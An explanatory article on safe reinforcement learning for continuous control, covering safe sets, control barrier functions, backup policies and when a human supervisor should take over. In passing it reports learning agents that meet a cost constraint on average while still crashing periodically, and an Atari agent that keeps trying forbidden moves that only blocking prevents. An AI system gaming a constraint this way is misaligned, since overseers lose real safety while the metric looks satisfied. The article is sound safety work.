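# Safe reinforcement learning with human intervention in continuous control

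## How a machine learns to control by trial and error, and why that is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by acting, observing the result and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers apply it to machines such as cars, robot arms and the cooling plants of data centres. Controlling such machines is called continuous control when the agent issues real-valued commands, such as a steering angle, a braking force or the torque at a joint. An untrained agent has not yet learned what brakes do or that it must avoid pedestrians, so it can do harm while it learns. It can also do harm in use, when it meets a situation its training did not include. One safeguard is a human supervisor who watches the machine and replaces the agent's commands with their own when danger nears. The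 supervisor's commands are typically conservative, meaning that they preserve safety even at the expense of progress on the task.

### Driving as a decision problem

An agent driving a car might set the acceleration and steering ten times a second. At each step it receives the state, a description of the current situation that covers the car's speed, its position in the lane, the bend ahead and other vehicles. It then chooses an action, which here is a pair of numbers for acceleration (negative when braking) and steering angle. The car moves, and the agent receives a new state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. The agent chooses each action from the state using a rule called its policy, $\pi$, and training changes that rule.

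In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) set up a real two-seat electric Renault in this way on a private 250-metre road. The state was one forward-facing camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle. The action was a steering angle and a target speed, which a conventional controller converted into throttle. The reward was forward speed, and each run, or episode, ended when the safety driver took control, so the agent's score was the distance it covered before a human intervened.

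A problem that has these parts is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state and action, perhaps with some randomness. Formally, the process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Driving fits this definition only roughly, because a single camera image does not show a cyclist who has just passed behind a van.

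The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of 0.1-second steps with $\gamma = 0.95$, which correspond to two seconds. With these settings, a crash five seconds away counts for only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent, of its full weight, so choosing the discount factor is partly a decision about safety.

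A value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ gives the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from there on. Its companion $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. For a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, the two ends of a single step must agree:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s', \pi(s')) \,\right]$$

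This is the Bellman equation, and much of reinforcement learning consists of forcing an estimate of $Q$ to satisfy it.

### Learning from stored experience

Kendall's team used an algorithm for real-valued actions from *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015). It trains two neural networks, a critic that estimates $Q$ and an actor that is the policy. After every step, the program saves a record $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, which has a fixed size and drops its oldest records when full. To learn, the program draws a random batch from the buffer and computes the target $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$ for each record. It moves the critic's estimate towards that target, then moves the actor towards actions with higher estimated $Q$. The batch is drawn at random because successive moments of driving are too similar to serve as independent examples.

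The target contains the action that the current policy would take next, but it does not depend on how the recorded action $a$ was chosen. This makes the learning off-policy, which means the agent can improve one policy using data from another. A human's steering during a takeover can therefore go into the same buffer as the agent's own, as long as the buffer stores the command that the car actually executed.

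With a compressed version of the camera image as input, the real car learned to drive the whole 250 metres without a takeover after 11 training episodes and 15 minutes. With raw pixels, it needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the safety driver still had to step in once during the test. A car that drove straight at constant speed averaged 22.7 metres per takeover. These 2018 results came from an empty road, with a rule that ended the episode if the car went faster than 10 km/h.

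### Exploration and harm

An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action it currently rates best, it would never discover a better one. In continuous control the usual way to explore is to add random noise to the policy's output. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts from one step to the next, because a vehicle or limb with inertia hardly responds to jolts that cancel out. Kendall and colleagues describe a direct trade-off on the real car between the usefulness of the noise and the comfort of the safety driver. Wilder noise covered more situations, but the driver could more easily anticipate gentle noise that returned quickly to zero. The raw-pixel agent's 35 episodes covered 298.8 metres in total, or one interruption every eight or nine metres.

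Such noise does not depend on what is in front of the car. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the general point that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. A model-free agent estimates values directly from experience and builds no predictive model of the world. The problem follows from the update rule. An untrained critic assigns an arbitrary value to steering into a parked lorry, and no record in the buffer corrects that value until the car has hit something or come close enough to receive a penalty.

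A heavy penalty for crashing does not solve this problem, because the agent has to crash before the penalty can teach it anything. It usually has to crash many times, because each update carries the penalty's effect back by only one step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) tested penalties in four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a bounded region. The agent was penalised for entering a margin near the boundary, and six margin widths were tested with ten runs each. At every width, a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation, and in the spaceship tasks the penalties made performance worse. These results come from one algorithm in simple simulations, but the failure follows from how the learning works and does not look like the result of poor tuning.

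Saunders and colleagues discuss several ways an agent could avoid having to cause an accident to learn about every danger. The agent can practise in a simulator, though accurately simulating the people around it is infeasible for many tasks. It can start from human demonstrations, though any deviation from them may still be unsafe. A model-based agent could in principle infer a danger it has never encountered, much as chemists avoid a compound to which nobody has ever been exposed. Each of these methods gives the agent knowledge from a source other than trial and error in the dangerous situation itself.

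Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem to two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. It therefore risks permanently low reward whether it tries an unfamiliar action or avoids it. Most learning theory avoids this problem, typically by assuming either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh in each episode, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. On the 250-metre road, the safety driver made the second assumption true by driving the car back to the middle of the lane, which would not be possible after a collision at speed.

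### Why real-valued actions make it harder

If an agent chose from a short list of manoeuvres, a program could check each one in every state and rule out the dangerous ones. Continuous control has no such list, and although a designer can create one by allowing only certain settings, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of controls. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints, where even three settings per joint, the coarsest useful grid, yield $3^7 = 2187$ actions. A car with two controls and a hundred settings for each has 10,000 actions in every state. A coarser grid has fewer actions but can make control less smooth. In simulation, Kendall and colleagues found that discrete commands produced jerky driving.

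A slightly different steering angle normally produces a slightly different path, so a judgement about one action usually applies to similar actions. Dalal and colleagues use this smoothness. It helps least near contact, where a one-degree change in steering can turn a near miss into a collision.

### Putting a limit on expected cost

The standard way to write safety into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, each step now carries a cost $c$, for instance 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise. In the form that Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use, the task is

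$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $J_c$ the expected discounted sum of costs and $d$ the limit. If a crash ends the trip and costs 1, then $J_c$ is, apart from discounting, the probability of a crash, and $d = 0.01$ permits one trip in a hundred to end in one. The limit concerns an average. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such cumulative constraints from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every step; a minimum distance to pedestrians is naturally of the instantaneous kind.

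The formula also describes the policy that training is meant to deliver, and places no condition on the policies the agent runs on the way there. The most common algorithms attach a price $\lambda$ to cost, let the agent maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and adjust the price after each batch of trips:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

with a step size $\eta$. The price rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit.

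As a made-up example, suppose reckless driving crashes on one trip in five and earns 0.2 more reward per trip than careful driving, which never crashes. Let $d = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$, and start the multiplier $\lambda$ at zero. Reckless driving scores higher after the penalty as long as $\lambda$ is below 1, and each reckless batch raises $\lambda$ by 0.19, so the agent drives six reckless batches before switching to careful driving. Each careful batch then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.01 until reckless driving scores higher again. The agent settles into a cycle of one reckless batch and nineteen careful ones. This averages exactly 0.01 crashes per trip, so the constraint is formally met even though the agent keeps crashing.

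Real policies change more gradually than this, but the pattern is familiar. Belouadah and colleagues attribute oscillation and prolonged violations to the lag in adjusting the penalty, and they propose measuring how often an agent breaks its constraint throughout training. In vehicle control, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe outcomes oscillated in every training scenario for two such methods, although it used only one random seed for the comparison. One of the two was a constrained successor to the algorithm in Kendall's car. Other algorithms try to enforce the limit at every update, but Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that these are difficult to scale because of the computation they need.

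### Three periods in which harm can occur

Anyone who claims that a system is safe therefore has to specify the period they mean. During training, the agent's policy is still changing. In supervised deployment, training is over and the machine is at work, but a supervisor can still take over. In unsupervised deployment, nobody can take over and only the agent's own policy acts. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt a definition of safe reinforcement learning that requires safety during learning "and/or" deployment, so two systems can both meet it but protect people at entirely different times.

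A learner that meets its cost limit at the end of training may have crashed repeatedly along the way. The opposite case, in which training is safe but the learned policy is not, is easier to overlook. Suppose a supervisor corrects the steering at every sharp bend during training, and the learning algorithm credits the agent with the good result. The car never leaves the road under the executed policy, which combines the agent's actions with the human's, but the agent's own policy would still drive straight on at the bend. In supervised deployment, the supervisor has to keep correcting this fault, which otherwise goes largely unnoticed. Without the supervisor, the car leaves the road at the first sharp bend. Similarly, when Saunders and colleagues tested their scheme on Atari games, an agent that had mastered Pong kept attempting forbidden moves that only the scheme's blocking prevented. Wagener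 and colleagues observe that some intervention methods do not let the agent learn to be safe by itself, which matters if the protective mechanism is available only during training.

### One turn of the supervised loop

Saunders and colleagues gave an early formal account of the human's role in this process. They call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, but driving too slowly is a mistake the agent may make while it learns.

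In one step of their scheme, the agent driving the car observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a$, say full acceleration with the wheel straight. The human supervisor sees both the state and the proposal. If the proposal is acceptable, it goes to the car unchanged. If a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, the supervisor sends a safe action $a^*$ instead, here firm braking. After the car moves, the agent gets the ordinary reward if the supervisor accepted its proposal, and a penalty $r^*$ if not. The program stores the state, the proposed action and a label recording whether the supervisor blocked it, along with any substitute action and penalty. The agent can thus learn that its proposal was bad without anyone suffering the consequences. The scheme works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only what passes between the agent and the world.

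Real driving differs from this in two ways. First, Kendall's safety driver did not see the agent's actions in advance, whereas Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down so that a person could judge each action before it took effect. The driver took the wheel once the car had visibly gone wrong, so the car had already carried out some of the agent's bad actions. Second, a takeover does not always mean that the agent made a mistake. Other drivers sometimes wanted to use the test road, so Kendall's team built in an "undo" command that discarded the interrupted episode and restored the agent to its earlier state. Without it, the agent would have learned from interruptions that had nothing to do with its driving.

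## Safe states and the conservative action that preserves them

Braking for a pedestrian prevents harm only if the car can still stop in time. A car one metre from a wall and heading straight at it at 15 m/s (54 km/h) has not crashed yet. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s each second, it will still hit the wall at 14.6 m/s under full braking, and the 0.07 seconds before impact is too short to steer around it.

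Engineers therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which no harm is occurring, so the car stays in it until it touches the wall. The safe set contains only the constraint-set states from which some available sequence of actions avoids all later harm. The car leaves this set earlier, when it can no longer avoid the wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. A pilot just over 30 metres from the leader is obeying the rule but may be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

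For the car and the wall, let $d$ be the distance, $v$ the speed and $b$ the strongest braking available. The constraint set is $d > 0$. If braking is the only way out, the safe set is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $b = 6$ m/s², a car one metre from the wall is in the safe set only at speeds up to 3.5 m/s. If worn brakes reduce $b$ to 3 m/s², that limit falls to 2.4 m/s. The constraint set has not changed, but the safe set is smaller because it depends on what the machine can do as well as on where the wall is.

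### Why one safe step at a time is enough

A set of states $S$ is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, at least one available action leads to a next state that is also in it. Writing $f(s,a)$ for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, the condition is

$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } f(s,a) \in S.$$

*Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives "viability" as another name for controlled invariance. The safe set is controlled-invariant. If some sequence of actions avoids harm forever from a state $s$, the rest of the sequence avoids harm forever from the state reached after the first action, so that state is also in the safe set. Conversely, any controlled-invariant set inside the constraint set contains only safe states, because a controller can always choose actions that keep the state inside it.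 The safe set is thus the largest controlled-invariant set within the constraint set. Finding all of it is often too hard, so an engineer can use a smaller controlled-invariant set, but the backup will then override the agent in some safe states.

Supervision then follows a simple rule. The agent proposes an action $a$, and the machine executes

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } f(s,a) \in S,\\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

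Here $\pi_b$ is the backup policy, which chooses for every state in $S$ an action that keeps the machine in $S$. We can prove by induction that this prevents harm. The machine starts in $S$, and at each step either the agent's action or the backup action keeps it there, so it never leaves $S$. Since $S$ lies within the constraint set, no harm occurs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) bases its survey of methods with hard guarantees on this induction and notes that the replacement action could come from a human.

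The argument assumes nothing about the agent. It holds for a trained policy, an untrained network or an agent that deliberately steers at walls, so this kind of protection can cover training. It does require someone or something to predict the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including disturbances and what the modeller doesn't know. If a gust of wind or a patch of ice could lead to several next states, all of them must lie in $S$. Harm must also be impossible between checks, and a car that makes ten decisions a second at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres in that time.

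### What the induction assumes of a human

When the backup is a human supervisor, that person both performs the check and supplies the action. The induction then holds only if, every time the agent's proposed action would take the machine out of the safe set, the supervisor sees the danger, knows an action that would keep the machine inside, and can apply it before the machine leaves. A single lapse breaks the induction, because once the machine is outside the safe set, avoiding harm depends on luck.

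These conditions can fail separately. A parked van can hide a child from an attentive driver. A supervisor who has never driven on ice may see a skid coming but make it worse by locking the wheels. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in which the means of acting failed. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger and knew the remedy. He called for it three times, at about 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, but he could act only by radio and the student could not hear him. A program on board, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here a human was flying and a program was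 the backup, but a remote supervisor whose video link to a car that is learning to drive freezes is in much the same position as the instructor.

### How much room a human delay takes up

The need to act in time can be turned into metres. At 15 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², a car needs $15^2/(2 \times 6) = 18.75$ metres to stop. Suppose that 1.5 seconds pass between the moment the danger becomes visible and the moment the supervisor's braking takes effect. (The figure is an assumption for the example; real delays vary with the person and the situation.) The agent remains in control during that time. If it accelerates at $a$ for a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the total distance is

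$$D = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}.$$

| What the agent does before the brakes act | Distance before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 m | 15 m/s | 18.75 m | 18.75 m |
| Holds its speed for 1.5 s | 22.5 m | 15 m/s | 18.75 m | 41.25 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1.5 s | 24.75 m | 18 m/s | 27 m | 51.75 m |

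The safety margin has to allow for the worst the agent can do before the human acts. An untrained agent may not hold its speed, and one that explores with random noise will sometimes accelerate during the delay. A supervisor who judges by the car's present speed might expect it to stop with nearly four metres to spare when it is 45 metres from the wall. If the agent speeds up during the delay, the car hits the wall at 9 m/s.

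The supervisor therefore has a smaller region to defend than the safe set. It consists of the states from which, whatever the agent does during the delay, no harm occurs and the machine is still in the safe set when the delay ends. The supervisor has to start reacting while the car is in this smaller region. The region also matters when control goes back to the agent, because a supervisor who hands over as soon as the car is barely inside the safe set may be unable to take control back in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, lists similar requirements for safe switching: a justified recoverable region, enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching, and rules for returning control.

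Designers can cut the worst-case stopping distance from 51.75 metres to 34.5 by halving the delay to 0.75 seconds, or to 41.25 by keeping the 1.5-second delay but forbidding the agent to accelerate near obstacles. Lowering the speed helps far more. At 10 km/h, the limit that Kendall's team set for their learning car, a car with the same brakes and 1.5-second delay needs only 4.8 metres to stop if its speed does not rise. This is a good reason to begin training at low speed, though it doesn't show how the agent will behave at speeds it has never tried.

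### Dangers that begin long before the harm

Saunders and colleagues call a danger locally avoidable if a correction at the last moment can prevent it. In the video game Pong, they forbade the agent's paddle from entering a strip at the bottom of the screen, and a single upward move just before the paddle entered was enough to keep it out. Losing a point often can't be prevented this way, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier and the paddle is already too far from the ball to reach it.

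Saunders and colleagues (2017) used only locally avoidable dangers, which a late correction can avert, in all three of their games. The human therefore had to recognise an imminent catastrophe but needed no skill at the game, so the results are evidence about the easier kind of danger. Saunders and colleagues note that driving contains both kinds and expect human intervention to be more useful for locally avoidable dangers.

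The difference depends on how far the edge of the safe set lies from the harm. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s with the brakes of the example can stop in 19 centimetres, so its supervisor needs to watch only what is directly in front of it. A car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane road may leave the safe set while the road ahead still looks clear, because beyond a certain point it can neither finish the manoeuvre before an oncoming car arrives nor drop back behind the lorry. The conservative action was to stay in lane, and the supervisor had to choose it when nothing was visibly wrong. The same problem develops more slowly when a heavy vehicle starts down a long mountain descent in too high a gear, since its brakes may overheat and fade several minutes later.

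The definition of the safe set already covers these cases because it refers to everything that can follow from a state. A human supervisor won't necessarily anticipate dangers that far ahead. Someone who responds only to closeness will catch the danger with the delivery robot but miss it with the overtaking car, so supervising against dangers with early causes requires someone who could do the task well themselves.

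### When stopping is the wrong action

Braking is the conservative action for a car facing a wall, but on a motorway it can cause a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes fully while another follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and has equally good brakes, the second car needs 45 metres more than the first to stop, so it hits the first car. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* that stopping on a highway is more dangerous than stopping elsewhere, so a designer may require the vehicle to pull over to the shoulder first. They suggest a similar rule against stopping in an intersection.

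A robot arm holding a heavy casting above a workbench has the same difficulty, because "stop" could mean several things. Cutting the power makes an arm without brakes sag and lower the load, while opening the gripper drops it at once. Freezing the joints holds the casting up for as long as the motors and grip can bear the weight, which leaves time to set it down. But if the casting is already pressing on someone's hand, freezing keeps the pressure on, so the conservative action is to lift.

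A conservative action must lead to a situation in which the machine can remain without harm. Hobbs and colleagues describe how this situation differs between vehicles. A ground vehicle or a hovering aircraft can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup leads to a circle that it can fly repeatedly. A spacecraft's backup may lead to a safe orbit. A human supervisor usually chooses a suitable situation without thinking about it, but can't do so with an emergency button that does the same thing in every state.

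Whether a state is safe may also depend on other people. A car would have to keep an impractically large distance from other cars to be safe from a driver who is trying to hit it. Inala and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only if other road users take some reasonable evasive action when they need to, such as braking at a minimum rate. The robot car may enter an intersection ahead of a human driver if that driver could avoid a collision by braking slightly, and otherwise it lets the driver go first. In simulation, including runs in which real people drove the other car by keyboard, the robot avoided accidents even with a controller that ignored humans. Assuming that others will take evasive action enlarges the set of states that count as safe, but it relies on people who have not agreed to act that way.

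### Backups that engineers can calculate

The backup can also be a program. An engineer who knows enough about the machine can then calculate the states from which the program can keep it safe, but nobody can do this for a human driver.

Reachability analysis does this by working backwards from harm. Start with the constraint set and call it $K_0$. Remove every state from which no control $u$ keeps the next state in the set against every possible disturbance $w$, and repeat:

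$$K_{i+1} = \{\, s \in K_i : \text{there is a } u \text{ such that } f(s,u,w) \in K_i \text{ for every } w \,\}.$$

The states that remain after all the rounds form the safe set. The removed states form the backward reachable tube, which *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines as the states from which failure within a given time is inevitable under the worst disturbance, whatever the controls. For machines that move in continuous time, engineers solve the Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation instead of running this loop. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that its solution gives the safe set and a controller that keeps the machine inside it. They treat the problem as a game in which the disturbance may respond to every choice the controller makes.

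The method needs the equations of motion and limits on the disturbance. If rain can reduce the car's braking from 6 m/s² to as little as 4, the calculation uses 4, and the stopping distance from 15 m/s grows from 18.75 to 28.1 metres. The greater obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a grid with 100 points for each variable, the car and the wall need 10,000 points, because their state has two variables, distance and speed. The eight-variable model that Inala and colleagues use for two cars would need $10^{16}$. Bansal and colleagues review ways to split some problems into smaller ones, but *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives exponential growth as the reason the classical method is limited to systems with few variables.

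A control barrier function replaces the grid with a formula. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive exactly on the set to be protected, and it comes with a rule for how fast $h$ may fall. The idea goes back to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, whose 1942 paper appears in English in the work of Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo's theorem states that, under mild conditions, a machine that starts in the set $h \ge 0$ stays there if and only if $h$ is never decreasing when the machine is on the boundary. A controller that applied this literally would do nothing until the last instant. The modern condition, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present it, applies everywhere in the set. Some available action must always satisfy

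$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and on the boundary not at all.

The wall example shows what this does to an agent. Take $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left over after full braking, and let $\alpha(h) = h$, with time in seconds. Working out $\dot h$ gives a limit on the acceleration $a$ that the agent may command:

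$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 15 m/s and 48.75 metres from the wall, the agent may accelerate at up to 6 m/s². At the same speed, it may not accelerate at 33.75 metres, must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 26.25 metres, and must brake fully at 18.75 metres. A filter that enforces this limit usually projects the agent's command, meaning it changes the command as little as possible, so the car slows smoothly instead of jolting as it would with a switch to full braking.

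The formula was easy to find because a car braking in a straight line is a simple system. For most machines, it is hard to find a valid $h$ that respects the limits of the motors and brakes. Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct $h$ from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving. For each state, $h$ is the smallest safety margin that the machine would have at any time during that manoeuvre. This requires a good manoeuvre and a model that predicts where it leads.

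### Growing a small certified set

Many recent methods build on that last idea. The engineer first certifies a small set in which a simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely, such as the states close to driving steadily in the middle of the lane. To test another state, the program simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulated path stays in the constraint set and ends in the small set within $T$ seconds, the starting state is safe. The states that pass this test form a controlled-invariant set, often much larger than the one the engineer certified. The program only has to test the states the machine is about to enter, so it doesn't need to map the larger set's boundary.

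*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three ways of using such simulations. The backup control barrier function keeps the machine inside the enlarged set by limiting the agent's commands near the edge. Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper simulate the agent controlling the machine for a while and the backup then taking over, and they switch to the backup if the combined path fails the test. Simulating further ahead lets more states pass, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it also makes predictions more sensitive to noise. Starting from a larger certified set therefore helps. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges that set in advance by calculating states from which the machine can reach the original set and extending the backup controller to cover them.

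Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, improve the backup policy instead. They train it by reinforcement learning to reach the small certified set quickly without leaving the constraint set on the way. The learned policy needs no certificate of its own. If it performs badly from some state, that state fails the simulation test, so a poor backup makes the protected set smaller but not unsafe. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the learned backup covered a third of the test region, compared with 23 per cent for a conventional one. With a longer simulation, it covered 98.18 per cent of the safe set found by reachability analysis, in the cross-section they compared. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables flying loops under a ceiling, the share of relevant states from which the backup could recover rose from 60 to 84 per cent. Neither task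 produced a violation in 10,000 test episodes. The guarantee assumes known dynamics without random disturbances, so it does not extend to a real quadrotor flying in a crosswind.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the assumption that the dynamics are known. The method learns them from the machine's own experience using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with a measure of its uncertainty, which is large where data are scarce. It then uses the model to predict a widening region of possible states under the backup policy. The agent may act only if the whole region stays within the constraint set and ends inside the certified set. Because the predictions are uncertain, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

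By the end of training, the method had no violations in any of ten simulated environments. Some occurred early in training, when an untrained agent most needs protection, because the model was not yet accurate. The method also requires a backup controller and a certified set from the start. In the hardest test, a one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forward, the backup overrode the agent at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed safe and earned 1,000 points, exactly the bonus for staying upright.

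Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) prove in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* that no policy can guarantee zero violations if the controller knows only the present state and not how the machine drifts on its own. At the edge of the set to be protected, whatever correction the controller chooses, the unknown drift could be stronger. They also show that a very short history of states and actions can be enough, because it shows how the machine is moving under the last command, provided the controller knows in advance roughly how its commands act, for example that steering left turns a vehicle left. Their proof also requires commands that can immediately push the state in any direction. A car fails this condition because the brakes change its speed immediately but its position only with time.

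### What the human supplies instead

A human supervisor does not need equations of motion, disturbance limits or a certified set. The supervisor relies instead on a practical sense of how the machine responds and on expectations about what other people will do, and chooses a destination that suits the moment, such as the hard shoulder or an empty stretch of bench. The supervisor also recognises harms that nobody wrote down, whereas a program enforces only the constraints it was given. If the engineer defined harm as touching another vehicle, the calculated backup may well take the car through a flooded underpass.

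With a human backup, nobody can inspect the boundary of the safe set. Two supervisors will disagree about when a car can still stop, and the same supervisor may judge differently when tired, so the induction relies on a set that no one has written down or checked. A human is also slower than an automatic filter. The safety filter of Yun and colleagues took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on the quadrotor, not counting the time a real machine needs to sense and respond. A car at 15 m/s travels less than a centimetre in that time, but more than 20 metres if a human takes 1.5 seconds to respond.

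The two kinds of backup can work together. The F-16 system starts its recovery manoeuvre automatically, but it must also let the pilot start the manoeuvre manually or interrupt it. The supervisor of a learning car could similarly have a control that starts a tested pull-over manoeuvre. The supervisor would still have to see the danger and react in time, but would not need the skill to carry out the manoeuvre.

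## Deciding when the human takes over

A supervised system needs a trigger, the rule or judgement that determines when a takeover begins, because even a well-tested pull-over manoeuvre fails if it starts too late. Depending on the trigger, a human or a program judges the present state, the action the agent proposes, or a forecast of where the machine is heading. Every trigger also has a threshold, the level of danger at which control changes hands, though few human supervisors could express theirs as a number.

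### Leaving the decision to the human

On Kendall's test road, the safety driver took the wheel when the car went wrong. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) turns this human-gated arrangement into a training method. It is a form of imitation learning, in which the agent copies a human's actions instead of maximising a reward. An earlier imitation method, DAgger, makes a weighted random choice at every step between sending the machine the human's command and sending it the agent's. To a driver this can feel like a lag in the steering, which may change how they drive. In HG-DAgger, the human takes the wheel, keeps it until the car is safe again, and hands it back. The agent trains on the human's commands during those recoveries and on some ordinary human driving.

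Kelly and colleagues write $\mathcal{P}$ for the permitted set, the states that the human judges safe enough for the agent to drive in. The car executes

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{P},\\ \pi_H(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human's policy. This resembles the switching rule for safe sets, but it tests the present state instead of the next one, and the set exists only in the human's judgement. To leave room for the human's delay, the permitted set has to be smaller than the safe set. Kelly and colleagues rule out their method wherever the human cannot quickly spot a dangerous situation and react to it.

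Kelly and colleagues also tried to infer the human's threshold for taking over from the takeovers themselves. Their agent consists of several neural networks, and they measure its "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs differ. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the records. In a simulation of a road with parked cars, the trained agent had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states with doubt below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started from states above it. A slightly higher threshold labelled dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one labelled safe areas as dangerous. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy and left its use as an automatic trigger to later work. On a real car dodging simulated obstacles, their agent had no collisions and never left the road. An agent trained with DAgger collided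 once and left the road once in about a kilometre, so the comparison is based on very few events.

### Letting a program call the human

A human-gated trigger requires constant attention, and one person can hardly give that to several machines at once. In a machine-gated system, a program watches the agent and calls the human. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two signals for this. One is novelty, which they measure, much like doubt, by the spread of several networks' outputs. The other is risk,

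$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\mathcal{G}}$ estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. The second signal covers familiar but delicate moments, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf. It concerns failure at the task, however, and not harm. A ring wedged harmlessly against a peg counts as risky, while a fast movement past someone's face does not if it reliably reaches the goal.

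The thresholds come from a budget for the human's time. With a budget of 1 per cent, the program calls the human when novelty or risk exceeds the level that only 1 per cent of earlier states exceeded. This limits the workload, but the threshold then depends on the human's availability instead of the danger. If 5 per cent of states are dangerous, most of them will produce no call, and if none are, the program will still call the human for about the top 1 per cent. The full budget also applies to novelty and risk separately. In one experiment, novelty caused switches at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, almost twice the budget in total.

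Control returns to the robot only when its command nearly matches the human's and the estimated risk is below the median. These conditions are stricter than those for a takeover, so control does not switch back and forth.

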